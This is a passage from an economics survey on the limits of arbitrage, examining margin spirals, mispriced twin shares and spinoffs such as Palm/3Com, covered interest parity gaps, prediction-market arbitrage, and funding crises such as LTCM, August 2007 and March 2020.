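Shleifer and Vishny doubt that restrictions on withdrawals or money from outsiders would help much in an extreme case. Few clients accept long restrictions, which could leave them stuck with a bad manager. Lenders can demand repayment sooner than clients can leave, and a manager who fears withdrawals may sell before they start. Outsiders with plenty of money often know little about the market in question. These arguments are reasonable, but the model assumes a shortage of outside money, so it provides no evidence of how common that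 shortage is.

The model is also consistent with Friedman's view that successful speculators stabilize prices. Its arbitrageurs make money on average and push the price towards fundamental value. But they lose money when the price is farthest from that value, which is also when they do the least to correct the price.

### Lenders who tighten their terms

A trader who borrows can be forced to sell even if her clients are patient. Suppose she has $10 of her own and borrows $90 to buy $100 of shares, the most she can hold when the required margin is 10 per cent. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, they are worth $95, and her equity is $5 because she still owes $90. At a 10 per cent margin, she can now hold only $50 of shares, so she must sell $45. If her lender also doubles the margin to 20 per cent, she can hold only $25 and must sell $70 instead. If she had bought the shares entirely with her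 own money, the 5 per cent fall would not have forced her to sell anything.

Her sales may lower the price again. If she has cut her position to $50 and the price drops by another 2 per cent, her equity falls to $4 and she can hold only $40. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, call this a loss spiral, in which losses force sales that lower prices and cause more losses. In a margin spiral, the sales make the market look riskier, so lenders raise margins, which forces more sales. The two spirals reinforce each other.

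Lenders can ask for more security when an asset has become cheap. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, they set the margin so that the next price move has only about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it. A lender who knows that the asset is underpriced and will soon recover can accept a smaller margin, because the expected recovery gives some protection against bad news. But a lender who sees only prices can't tell a forced sale from bad news about the asset, and big price moves tend to follow other big moves, so this lender asks for a larger margin after a big move. In the simplest case of one numerical example, the margin is about $30 after a price change of $10 and about $44 after a change of $30.

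Such lenders can make a market fragile. In the same example, an asset that last traded at $130 is now worth $120, and customers want to sell 30 units of it to traders who have $900 of capital between them. The price can settle at $120, because the change from $130 is small enough to keep margins low and the traders can afford to buy all 30 units. But it can also settle at about $94, where the larger change leads lenders to ask for more margin and the traders cannot buy enough to bring the price back up. If the traders' capital falls to $750, the higher price is no longer possible. As capital shrinks, there must be some point at which a tiny further loss makes the price drop abruptly.

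The spiral has a limit in this example. Once the price falls below about $100, lenders begin to suspect that forced sales explain the fall, so they ask for less margin than such a large price change would otherwise require. The model also assumes that traders cannot raise new capital until the missing buyers arrive. If traders can raise capital quickly, both spirals should stop early.

### Telling the explanations apart

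Gromb and Vayanos observe that limits on borrowing and limits on the money clients provide have many of the same effects. Both can force arbitrageurs to sell into a falling market, and both give them a reason to keep cash in reserve beforehand. A price collapse during forced sales is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other. The models differ more in their predictions about which assets become mispriced and when.

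De Long and colleagues' model is the only one in which a price gap can last when nobody is short of money. An asset exposed to changing opinions should sell, on average, for less than an otherwise identical asset, even if noise traders are neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average. With the numbers used earlier and ρ* set to zero, the average price would be 0.50. De Long and colleagues use this to explain why closed-end funds, which hold a portfolio of shares and issue shares of their own, often trade below the value of what they own. The gap should shrink once investors know when the fund will pay out that value, because getting their money back no longer depends on other people's opinions.

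In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients withdraw money from arbitrage funds after losses, even if the funds have no debt and even if the losing trades have become more attractive. Funds with long records should keep more of their clients and earn more over time, because they still have money to invest when prices are farthest from value. Shleifer and Vishny also disagree with De Long and colleagues about which risks matter. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs specialize in a few assets, so they cannot diversify away errors about single companies as De Long and colleagues' arbitrageurs can. Volatile shares should therefore stay mispriced for longer, and some will be overpriced and earn poor returns. Under standard theory, by contrast, investors who had to bear that extra risk would demand higher returns.

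In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, mispricing depends on an asset's margin, the part of a position that traders must fund with their own capital rather than borrowing. When capital is scarce, the gap between price and value in each asset that traders hold equals its margin multiplied by the extra profit that another dollar of capital could earn. If that profit is 10 cents, an asset with a margin of $10 is mispriced by $1 and one with a margin of $30 by $3. Otherwise unrelated assets should therefore become mispriced together, because the same traders hold them, and those with the highest margins should be mispriced most.

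## Price comparisons: different prices for the same cash flows

In real markets, unlike in the models, hardly anyone knows the right price. But when two claims to the same cash flows have different prices, economists can be sure that at least one price is wrong and ask what stopped traders from correcting it.

Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, point out that a trader who buys the cheaper claim and shorts the more expensive one still faces noise-trader risk. If the prices must converge by a known date, that risk matters only until then, and the main remaining obstacle is the cost of trading and holding the position. Real pairs of securities present different obstacles, so comparing them helps show which obstacles matter.

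### Twin shares

In 1907 Royal Dutch, a Dutch company, and Shell, a British one, agreed to run their businesses as one and split the cash flows 60:40, while keeping their shares separate. All of Royal Dutch's shares together should therefore have been worth 1.5 times all of Shell's, but they seldom were. De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009) found in *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* that the gap averaged 10 per cent in one direction or the other between 1980 and 2002. When the gap was widest, one company's shares were about 30 per cent too cheap relative to the other's.

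Froot and Dabora (1998), in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?*, found that a twin's relative price rises when the market where it trades most rises. De Jong and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, a 1 per cent rise in the Dutch market raised Royal Dutch by about 0.35 per cent relative to Shell, and a 1 per cent rise in the British market lowered it by about 0.5 per cent. Froot and Dabora tested explanations based on voting rights, currencies, dividend timing, the parent companies' spending and taxes. Only taxes could explain any of the pattern, and not all of it. The remaining explanations were local changes in mood, or something other than trading costs that kept investors from buying the cheaper twin.

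Nobody could exchange a Royal Dutch share for Shell shares, so an arbitrageur had to wait for the prices to converge, with no set date for when they would. De Jong and colleagues simulated the trade for 12 pairs of twin shares. They bought the cheap twin and shorted the expensive one when the gap reached 10 per cent, and closed the position when it fell to 5 per cent or after a year. After costs, the trades earned an average of 1.18 per cent a month. But 18 of the 127 trades reached the one-year limit, and 14 led to margin calls. Returns were also more volatile than those of the S&P 500, even though each trade was hedged.

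The price gap at Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, was about 10 per cent in January 1980 and about 5 per cent in May 1983, but it reached 39 per cent in between. A trader who bet on it narrowing and held on for the whole period made money, but she could not spread her risk by trading several twins, because the gaps at Unilever and Royal Dutch/Shell had a correlation of 0.86. De Long and colleagues expected arbitrageurs to leave this sort of shared error alone. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had a large bet on the Royal Dutch/Shell gap when it nearly failed in 1998.

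Two further comparisons suggest that these gaps persisted because they had no set closing date. When six pairs of twin companies announced that they would merge their shares, their prices moved sharply towards the correct ratio. De Jong and colleagues note that the gap is typically below 1 per cent when a share trades in two countries and investors can move it between them.

### Closed-end funds and Treasury bonds

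Closed-end funds also have no set date by which the share price must match the value of the portfolio, and a trader who buys a discounted fund and shorts its portfolio may see the discount grow. Discounts of 10 to 20 per cent were once normal. But a discount is weaker evidence of mispricing than a price gap between twin shares, because the fund's shareholders pay fees that they would avoid by holding the portfolio directly. Suppose a fund pays out 4.5 per cent of its assets each year and its managers take another 0.5 per cent, forever. Shareholders receive nine-tenths of the money paid out of the portfolio, so a 10 per cent discount is fair.

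Fees cannot explain why discounts swing from month to month, and they make premiums harder to justify. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Tour Through History's Most Entertaining Price Anomalies*, a fund called Capital Administration traded at a premium of 1,235 per cent in 1929, so its buyers were paying more than $13 for each dollar of assets.

When two bonds have the same cash flows, any gap between their prices should close by the time they mature. The US Treasury issues ordinary bonds, which make fixed payments, and inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. An investor can buy a linked bond and sign an inflation swap, a contract in which she hands over whatever inflation adds to her payments and receives fixed sums in return. With a few small adjustments, she then holds the same cash flows as an ordinary Treasury bond. Matthias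 Fleckenstein, Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig compared the two in *The TIPS–Treasury Bond Puzzle* (2014) and found that the ordinary bond was nearly always more expensive, at times by more than $20 for each $100 of face value. The total discrepancy exceeded $56 billion at one point.

Part of that gap may be justified, because ordinary Treasury bonds are easier to sell quickly and the other party to a swap can default. However, the gap narrowed when more capital flowed into the market, which suggests that a shortage of arbitrage capital also contributed.

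### Palm and 3Com

The best-known case involves 3Com, a profitable maker of computer networking equipment, and its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share, if the tax authorities approved. Any mispricing was therefore expected to end within a year. An investor who wanted 150 Palm shares could buy them directly, or buy 100 3Com shares and also get a stake in the rest of 3Com. So one 3Com share should have cost at least as much as 1.5 Palm shares.

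Palm closed that day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. The Palm shares that came with each 3Com share were worth 1.5 × $95.06, or $142.59, so the price put on everything else 3Com owned was

$81.81 − $142.59 = −$60.78 per share.

With the more exact ratio of 1.525, the figure is −$63.16 per share, or about −$22 billion for the whole company. Yet 3Com held more than $10 a share in cash and securities, and a share cannot be worth less than zero. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, but it lasted 47 trading days, until the tax authorities approved the plan and 3Com set a date for it.

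Lamont and Thaler searched for every American case from 1995 to 2000 in which a company sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised the rest to its shareholders. They found 18. In six of them, the price of the parent clearly implied a negative value for its other business:

| Subsidiary (parent) | Lowest implied value of the parent's other business, per parent share | Trading days before it first turned positive | Peak short positions, as a share of publicly traded subsidiary shares |
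|---|---|---|---|
| UBID (Creative Computers) | −$74.81 | 113 | 71% |
| Retek (HNC Software) | −$49.01 | 48 | 53% |
| PFSWeb (Daisytek) | −$13.72 | 81 | 64% |
| Xpedior (Metamor) | −$5.26 | 2 | 27% |
| Palm (3Com) | −$63.16 | 47 | 148% |
| Stratos Lightwave (Methode) | −$20.95 | 132 | 115% |

The last column points to the difficulty of shorting the subsidiary, which a trader had to do to profit from the gap. Shorting required borrowing shares, and because no central market exists for this, the trader or her broker had to find an owner willing to lend. Many of Palm's new owners had agreed not to lend at first, others were individuals whose brokers were not set up for it, and 3Com could not lend the 95 per cent it still held. Even a trader who found shares had to pay a high fee, put up more collateral if Palm's price rose, and risk the lender asking for the shares back at a bad moment.

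Palm shares became available to borrow only slowly. Short positions in Palm eventually exceeded the number of shares the public held, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The price gap shrank as short selling grew.

Options prices give an estimate of what shorting Palm cost. A trader can buy the right to sell a share at a set price and sell someone else the right to buy it at that price. This position gains and loses almost exactly as a short sale does, without borrowing any shares. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25, but a trader using options that expired in November could in effect sell it for only $39.12. The difference, 29 per cent of the share price over eight months, used up nearly all of the apparent profit, though Lamont made money on a few brief opportunities that remained.

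### How optimists set the price

High borrowing costs explain why arbitrageurs did not short Palm, but not why its price was so high to begin with. The economist Edward Miller had offered an explanation in 1977. When investors disagree about a share and the pessimists cannot sell it short, the pessimists can only stay out of the market, so the price reflects the optimists' opinions.

Suppose 1,000 investors can each hold one share of a new company, which has issued 200 shares. Their estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between $50 and $150, with an average of $100. The 200 most optimistic investors will buy the shares, and they all value a share at $130 or more, so the price is $130. If short sellers borrow and sell another 300 shares, there must be 500 buyers, and the price falls to $100. Without short selling, more disagreement raises the price. If the estimates run from $0 to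 $200 instead, the average is still $100, but the 200 most optimistic investors value a share at $160 or more, so the price rises to $160.

Palm fits this account well. It was a new company with an exciting product, people could reasonably disagree about its future, and only 5 per cent of its shares were available to buy.

But Miller's argument requires buyers to overlook the pessimists whom short-selling restrictions keep out of the market. Lamont and Thaler describe a 1987 model by Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia in which investors know about the restrictions, lower their own estimates to allow for the missing pessimists, and do not overpay on average. Evidence from ordinary shares favours Miller. Sneller (2025), in *Sentiment Feedback in Equity Markets*, cites a 2002 study by Karl Diether and colleagues in which the shares that analysts disagreed about most later earned unusually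 low returns. The study doesn't compare identical claims, however, so unmeasured differences in risk could still explain part of the result.

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that Palm was not mispriced. A Palm share in public hands, they say, was a different asset from one held by 3Com, because its owner could collect fees for lending it. In their broker's data, the fees were about 25 per cent a year in April 2000 and about 50 per cent after early May. If a share costs $100 and will earn $28 in fees before the spin-off, the same share inside 3Com is worth $72. The spin-off might also not have happened. In 30 per cent of 84 similar cases they cite, prices never converged. After allowing for both the fees and this uncertainty, they find that the implied value of 3Com's other business was always positive.

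This explains well why the gap did not offer easy money, but it is less convincing as a defence of Palm's price. A short seller who borrows a share sells it to a new owner, so every share ends up with an owner who is not lending it out. At the peak, investors therefore held a full $2.5 billion of Palm shares without earning any lending fees on them. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these investors may have doubted that the spin-off would happen. But on 17 March, anyone who wanted to own Palm until November could have used options to do so for $42.62 instead of $55.25, without relying on the spin-off. Lamont and Thaler's explanation, that many buyers did not know about the cheaper alternative, seems more likely.

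### The risk of being short

A short seller can also lose far more than she put in, while someone who buys a share for $65 can lose only $65. If the price rises, the short position becomes a larger part of the portfolio as its losses mount, whereas a purchased share becomes a smaller part as it falls.

GameStop, an American video-game retailer, showed how fast a short seller's losses can grow. Its business was shrinking, and by January 2021 short positions exceeded the number of shares available to the public. Individual investors, many of them following a Reddit forum, began buying the shares, partly to hurt the short sellers. The price closed at $65.01 on 22 January and at $347.51 three trading days later. By 19 February it was back to $40.59. A trader who shorted the shares on 22 January and held the position until 19 February would have made 38 per cent, but only if she could cover a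 paper loss of more than four times her original position. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund that had bet against GameStop, lost about half its value in January and received $2.75 billion from two other investment firms.

Short sellers who bought shares to close their positions added to the rise, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, concluded that they made up a small part of the buying. Most of it came from people who wanted to own the shares. GameStop's price is weaker evidence of mispricing than Palm's because there was no second price for the same cash flows to compare it with, but it better illustrates the risk of betting against a price that seems wrong.

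Conditions for short selling have been mixed since then. Hindenburg Research, which shorted companies and published allegations against them, announced in January 2025 that it was closing. South Korea lifted its short-selling ban in March 2025, after almost 17 months. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission had planned to make large short sellers report their positions every month, but a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the commission in August 2025. The commission later postponed the first reports until 2028.

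### Covered interest parity

Short-selling costs cannot explain gaps in the currency market, where traders can easily sell any major currency. Suppose a euro costs $1.00 and one-year interest rates are 5 per cent in dollars and 3 per cent in euros. An investor with dollars can lend them at 5 per cent, or she can change them into euros, lend those at 3 per cent, and sign a forward contract today that fixes the rate for changing them back. Both routes start and end in dollars and carry no currency risk, so they should pay the same. Under this rule, called covered interest parity, the forward rate should be 1.05/1.03, or about $1.0194 per euro.

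If the forward rate is $1.0223 instead, the route through euros pays 1.03 × 1.0223 − 1, or about 5.3 per cent. A bank that borrows $1 billion at 5 per cent and lends it through euros makes about $3 million. Before 2008 banks did this trade so readily that gaps between the major currencies were usually tiny.

The gaps have persisted since the financial crisis. In *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018), Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan found that neither default risk nor trading costs could explain them. They pointed to the cost of holding the trade on a bank's balance sheet. Regulators now require large banks to fund a minimum share of their total assets with shareholders' money, however safe the assets are. If the minimum is 3 per cent, the $1 billion trade needs $30 million of that money. If shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent a year, the trade has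 to earn $3 million a year to break even. A visible gap of 0.3 percentage points can therefore stay open indefinitely.

The timing of the gaps supports this explanation. Many banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter and want them to look small on that day. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found that the gap on a short contract jumps once the contract's term extends past the end of a quarter. Default risk doesn't obviously explain why the jumps follow the reporting calendar.

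Shin (2026), in *Tuning in to Frequencies*, finds a similar pattern in options on American share indexes between 2016 and 2025. Quoted prices obey the law of one price almost exactly, but the interest rate they imply differs from the market rate, and the difference varies with the returns that arbitrageurs might have earned elsewhere. For S&P 500 options, Shin could explain 31 per cent of the variation in this difference, and 40 per cent after adding recent trends in foreign shares, foreign government bonds and gold. This is a correlation, and Shin chose the three assets partly because they fitted well, but the result makes sense if arbitrageurs could use the same capital for other trades.

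For the bank, a gap of this kind only covers the cost of closing it, so one could argue that it is not an error. But a pension fund with spare dollars and no such capital rule could lend them through euros and earn the extra 0.3 points, so the same cash flows still have two different prices.

### Prediction markets

Some price gaps close almost at once. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "No" contract pays $1 if it does not. One of each always pays $1 in total, so anyone who can buy the pair for less than $1 is guaranteed a profit.

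In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) checked more than 75 million snapshots of orders on 173 professional basketball games. They found only seven usable gaps of this kind, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. They took a snapshot only every four or five seconds, so this median is rough and they would have missed many shorter gaps. They also found 290 gaps between related markets, for example when a bet on a team to win by a wide margin cost more than a bet on the same team just to win. These lasted a median of 16 seconds. In about three-quarters of them, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average, which would earn roughly 15 cents at the median return of about 1 per cent.

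Other gaps on the same site last much longer. Suppose three candidates are running for an office and one of them must win. A set of Yes contracts, one on each candidate, will pay $1. If the set costs 97 cents, a buyer will make 3 cents, but only after the election. If the election is a year away and a safe deposit pays 4 per cent, she would earn more by leaving her money in the bank.

In a three-candidate market, holding No contracts on the first two candidates pays $1 if either of them wins and $2 if the third does, which is the same as holding $1 in cash and a Yes contract on the third. Polymarket lets traders exchange the No contracts for the cash and the Yes contract immediately, but not the reverse. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used this difference to study why price gaps persist. In a sample of hours from April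 and May 2026, they found 36 profitable gaps on the No side, where traders could get cash at once, and 2,098 on the Yes side, where traders generally had to wait for it.

Of the 624 gaps that Gebele and colleagues examined, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes. Most of the others closed quickly, with a median of 16 seconds on the Yes side and 8 seconds on the No side, though the No figure comes from only five cases. Some gaps lasted more than a day under an older market design that Polymarket replaced in late 2022. Competition seems to have reduced profits where conversion is possible. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026.

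These results are good evidence that arbitrage works when a trader can close the trade quickly and get her money back. They come from small markets, but they agree with the evidence from twin shares. In both cases, price gaps were smaller or rarer when traders could convert one claim into the other.

### What a comparison cannot detect

Palm's price could have been just as wrong without conflicting with 3Com's. If 3Com had closed at $160 on 2 March 2000, each 3Com share would have been worth more than the Palm shares that came with it, and Lamont and Thaler would have had no proof of an error, even though Palm's price would still have been $95.06. By the day before the spin-off in July, Palm had lost 61 per cent of its first-day closing price.

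The frequency of gaps is also a poor guide to the rest of the market. A third of Lamont and Thaler's 18 cases had negative values, but they warn against drawing conclusions from that proportion, since companies may choose to sell part of a subsidiary when its shares are likely to be overpriced. Comparisons of this kind also could not have shown whether the whole Nasdaq, where most American technology companies were listed, was overpriced when it peaked about a week after Palm's sale.

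## Crisis episodes: what happens to prices when arbitrageurs lose funding

A price gap may persist because traders lack capital or because they have noticed a risk that economists missed. Crises help to separate these explanations, because arbitrageurs sometimes lose money on one kind of asset and have to sell another. Suppose a hedge fund loses heavily when Russia defaults on its bonds, and sells bonds issued by American software companies to repay its lenders. The default has little bearing on those companies, so if their bonds become cheap relative to other claims on the same companies, the most likely cause is the fund's need for cash.

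Crisis episodes provide weaker evidence than an experiment, since a shock big enough to ruin a hedge fund usually frightens other investors too. The evidence is strongest when economists can estimate an asset's value from other prices and know who sold it and when.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included the economist Robert Merton. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and had borrowed roughly $25 for each dollar of it, mostly to bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. A 4 per cent fall in the value of its assets would therefore have wiped out its capital.

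On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors around the world moved into the safest and most easily sold securities, which widened the gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone, according to a chronology in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007). By the end of the month it had lost about half the capital it had in January. Other hedge funds and bank trading desks held many of the same positions, and their selling added to LTCM's losses.

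On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to rescue LTCM by putting in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought them together but lent no money. Many of the rescuers had lent to LTCM or traded with it, and if it had failed they would have had to sell its collateral into a falling market. Instead they sold its positions gradually, so the fund's own creditors became the patient buyers that the market lacked. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates three times that autumn, so it is hard to say how much of the later recovery in prices was due to the rescue.

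### Convertible bonds in 1998 and 2005

LTCM also sold convertible bonds, which the owner can exchange for a set number of the issuing company's shares. A combination of other securities pays almost the same as a convertible, so economists can estimate the convertible's value from the share price, the company's borrowing costs and the price of options. Arbitrageurs buy convertibles that are cheap by this measure and short the shares.

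Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino (2007), in *Slow Moving Capital*, found that LTCM's sales pushed convertibles to more than 4 per cent below their estimated value, nearly four standard deviations from the historical average. The fall in prices caused large losses at other hedge funds, which then sold as well. LTCM had lost its money mainly on other bets, and the estimated values of the convertibles had changed little. Prices took several months to return to normal. The evidence comes from a private data set, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

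After convertible bond funds earned poor returns in 2004, investors withdrew more than 20 per cent of the funds' capital in the first quarter of 2005. The funds sold bonds to pay them, prices fell, and the losses prompted more withdrawals. By mid-May the typical convertible traded 2.7 per cent below its estimated value. A fund holding $3 of bonds for each $1 of capital would lose about 8 per cent of its capital from a fall of that size, and convertible funds lost 7.2 per cent between January and May. By the end of the year, the 28 specialist funds that Mitchell and colleagues followed had sold 35 per cent of their convertibles.

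The 2005 shock had some connection to convertibles themselves, since clients left because of poor returns on them. But its timing suggests that the loss of funding drove the discount. Clients who wanted their money at the end of June or December typically had to give notice 45 days earlier, in mid-May or mid-November, and the discount was widest around those two deadlines. There is no obvious reason convertibles would be riskiest at those times. Prices rebounded in 2006, more than half a year after the first low.

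The obvious buyers were multi-strategy hedge funds, which advertise their ability to move money wherever returns look best. The 27 that already owned convertibles increased their combined holdings by 36 per cent during 2005, but one fund accounted for most of the increase. By the autumn of 2006, more than half of the 27 had reduced their holdings, and two large funds had reportedly replaced their convertible traders after losses. It seems that a fund's managers can misread a trader's losses just as outside clients do. One large fund, Amaranth, sold more than half of its convertibles after they had reached their cheapest point and expanded its energy trading, on which it lost $6 billion in September 2006. No central bank or private rescuer stepped in, so prices could recover only once traders raised money or better-funded ones arrived.

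Economists call this delay slow-moving capital. In *Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital*, Duffie (2010) explains that prices typically change sharply and then reverse more slowly, because sellers need time to find buyers and trading firms need time to raise money.

### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

Quantitative equity funds use computer models to choose hundreds or thousands of shares to buy and as many to short. They hold equal amounts of each, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly affect them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful funds suffered record losses, and press reports put losses for the month so far at 5 to 30 per cent. Yet the American stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, when the heavy losses began.

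The funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. Competition had made such strategies much less profitable. This one earned an average of 0.57 per cent a day in 1998, before trading costs, but only 0.15 per cent in 2006. To earn as much on its capital as in 1998, a fund in 2006 needed positions worth about eight times its capital instead of two. That week the strategy would have returned:

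| Date | Without borrowing | With positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Based on the sum of the daily returns, a fund with the larger positions would have lost less than 2 per cent if it had held them all week, but 25 per cent if it had closed them on Thursday evening.

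Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps one with losses on mortgage-related securities, sold its shares quickly because they were the easiest assets to sell. Funds with similar models owned similar shares, so they lost money and cut their own positions. The same simulated strategy had been almost unharmed in August and September 1998. By 2007, such strategies had more money behind them and used more borrowing. More firms also traded both shares and credit, so trouble in one market could spread more easily to the other.

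In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the main wave of selling to the morning of 6 August. They found signs that market makers, who normally buy from anyone in a hurry to sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August. That would explain why an ordinary amount of selling could do so much damage.

Nobody has identified the first seller or the buyers who ended the fall. Central banks lent heavily to banks that week but did not buy shares. Goldman Sachs and outside investors announced a $3 billion investment in one of its damaged funds on 13 August, after the rebound. Khandani and Lo call their account speculative, and they had no independent estimate of the shares' value. The main evidence for forced selling is Friday's reversal, because a lasting change in that value would not have reversed within days.

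### The Treasury cash–futures trade

A Treasury futures contract commits its seller to deliver a US government bond on a later date at a price set today. When that price exceeds the cost of buying a suitable bond and holding it until then, a hedge fund can buy the bond, sell the contract and keep the difference. This is the cash–futures trade, often called the basis trade. The fund pays for the bond mostly with repo, short-term loans secured by the bond itself. If the fund puts up $2 of its own money to make 20 cents on a $100 bond, it will earn 10 per cent, provided it can hold the trade until delivery. But if the bond first falls by 50 cents relative to the contract, the fund loses a quarter of its money on paper. The fund also has to pay the exchange cash every day that the contract rises, even when the bond has risen just as much.

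In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, mutual funds, hedge funds, and foreign governments and central banks sold Treasury bonds to raise cash. Treasury prices normally rise in a panic, but they fell. Annette Vissing-Jorgensen, in *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020 and the Response of the Federal Reserve* (2021), reports that the ten-year yield, which moves inversely to price, rose by 0.64 percentage points between 9 and 18 March. Bonds also fell relative to futures, so existing basis trades lost money just as new ones became more attractive.

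The Federal Reserve ended this episode by buying about $1 trillion of Treasury bonds in the first quarter of 2020. Vissing-Jorgensen found that yields responded more to the purchases, which accelerated on 19 March, than to the earlier announcement. This suggests that the market was short of money to hold the bonds. If investors had only needed reassurance about the future, the announcement should have had a larger effect.

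Whether lenders caused the shortage is less clear. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (2021), by Mathias Kruttli and three colleagues, found that hedge funds trading Treasuries lost 7 per cent on average that month and cut their Treasury positions by nearly 20 per cent, although their repo lenders had barely changed the amount or terms of their loans. Many funds seem to have sold as a precaution. Funds moved further into cash if they faced larger margin calls on futures or if their clients could withdraw sooner. Hedge funds were also only one group of sellers, so the episode is poor evidence that the basis trade caused the collapse, though unwinding the trade made it worse.

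A similar scare in April 2025 ended without central bank purchases. After President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April, the ten-year yield rose from about 4 per cent to about 4.5 per cent in about a week. Hedge funds sold Treasuries they had bought for a different trade, a bet that bonds would gain relative to interest-rate swaps. The basis trade, by then larger than in 2020, mostly stayed in place. Roberto Perli, who manages the Federal Reserve's securities holdings, said in a speech in May that he saw little sign of a large unwinding and that repo lending had continued smoothly. Trump's decision on 9 April to pause most of the tariffs also helped, so this was a milder test than March 2020.

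Regulators have since tried to make the market sturdier. In November 2025 they loosened the capital rule that had discouraged the largest American banks from holding Treasuries. The Securities and Exchange Commission has ordered traders to put most Treasury trades and repo loans through clearing houses, which guarantee both sides and collect margin. In February 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year. Clearing should make one fund's failure less likely to spread to its lenders, but a clearing house can demand more margin in a panic.

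### Funds whose clients cannot leave quickly

If withdrawals force arbitrageurs to sell at bad moments, funds that can delay withdrawals should recover better from losses. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, tested this with hedge fund returns from 1994 to 2007. Some funds delay withdrawals by locking up new money, typically for a year, while others require notice and pay clients only on certain dates.

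Hombert and Thesmar counted a year as bad if a fund earned less than short-term Treasury bills. In the year after a bad one, returns were 3.9 percentage points lower than otherwise among funds that clients could leave within three months, and 1.4 points higher among funds with longer waits. As the funding account predicts, a bad year also led to larger extra withdrawals from the first group (about 13.4 per cent of assets) than from the second (about 9.6 per cent). In the convertible sell-off of 2005, withdrawals came mainly from funds without strong restrictions, while better-protected funds took in new money.

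Protected managers did better than others only after losses, when a fund is at risk of losing its clients. If they were simply more skilful, they should also have done better after good years.

A fund would not necessarily gain 5.3 points by restricting withdrawals. Funds choose their own restrictions, and in Hombert and Thesmar's model those that trade in markets with deeper mispricings choose stricter ones, so some of the stronger rebound could come from the markets they trade in. Restrictions are also a partial remedy at best. Investors could withdraw the average dollar in the sample within about three months, less time than convertibles needed to recover in 2005. Restrictions on clients also do not stop lenders from cutting funding. Most convertible funds could limit withdrawals in 2008, but when the mortgage collapse left their banks short of funding, the banks cut their loans and the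 funds had to sell anyway.

### Had the assets become riskier?

Prices also fall when investors see more risk, as some had reason to in all of these crises. This effect is hard to separate from that of lost funding, and Chen's *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) shows why, using a common rule for limiting risk. The rule sets a trader's limit in proportion to her capital divided by volatility, so, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, she must hold less when she loses capital or when the market becomes more volatile. If she loses 10 per cent of her capital and volatility rises by half, her limit falls to 0.9/1.5, or 60 per cent of what it was, mostly because of the rise in volatility. Using American data on borrowing against shares from 1997 to 2026, Chen found that high levels of debt shrank much faster in volatile months than in calm ones. The rule predicts this,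 but as Chen acknowledges, the finding does not prove that a shortage of funding was the cause.

The convertible market in 2005 offers a cleaner test, because volatility and companies' borrowing costs changed little while the discount grew. Merger arbitrage in October 1987 also helps separate the effect of funding from that of risk. Merger arbitrageurs buy shares of companies that have accepted a takeover offer, which trade slightly below the offer price because the deal might fail. Mitchell and colleagues found that the typical gap was 3.3 per cent at the start of the month. It rose to 5.4 per cent by 16 October, after a congressional committee proposed a law against many takeovers, and to 15.1 per cent on 20 October, after the stock market crashed. Deals had become riskier, but 18 large Wall Street trading desks kept selling every day for the rest of the month, even after the market partly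 recovered and Congress signalled that it would drop the proposal. The gaps stayed wide for several months. Investors with spare cash, including Warren Buffett, bought these shares and earned excellent returns over the next year.

The risk explanation is strongest for 2008. Dealers' quotes that autumn implied that convertibles were as much as 13.7 per cent below their estimated value. Using actual trades, Lewis, Munyan and Verwijmeren (2024), in *Convertible Debt Arbitrage Crashes Revisited*, found a monthly discount of at most 5.1 per cent. They estimate that selling at once would have cost about 10 per cent, but most sellers seem to have avoided this by waiting for dealers to find a buyer. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the funds' losses came mostly from a fall in what the bonds were worth.

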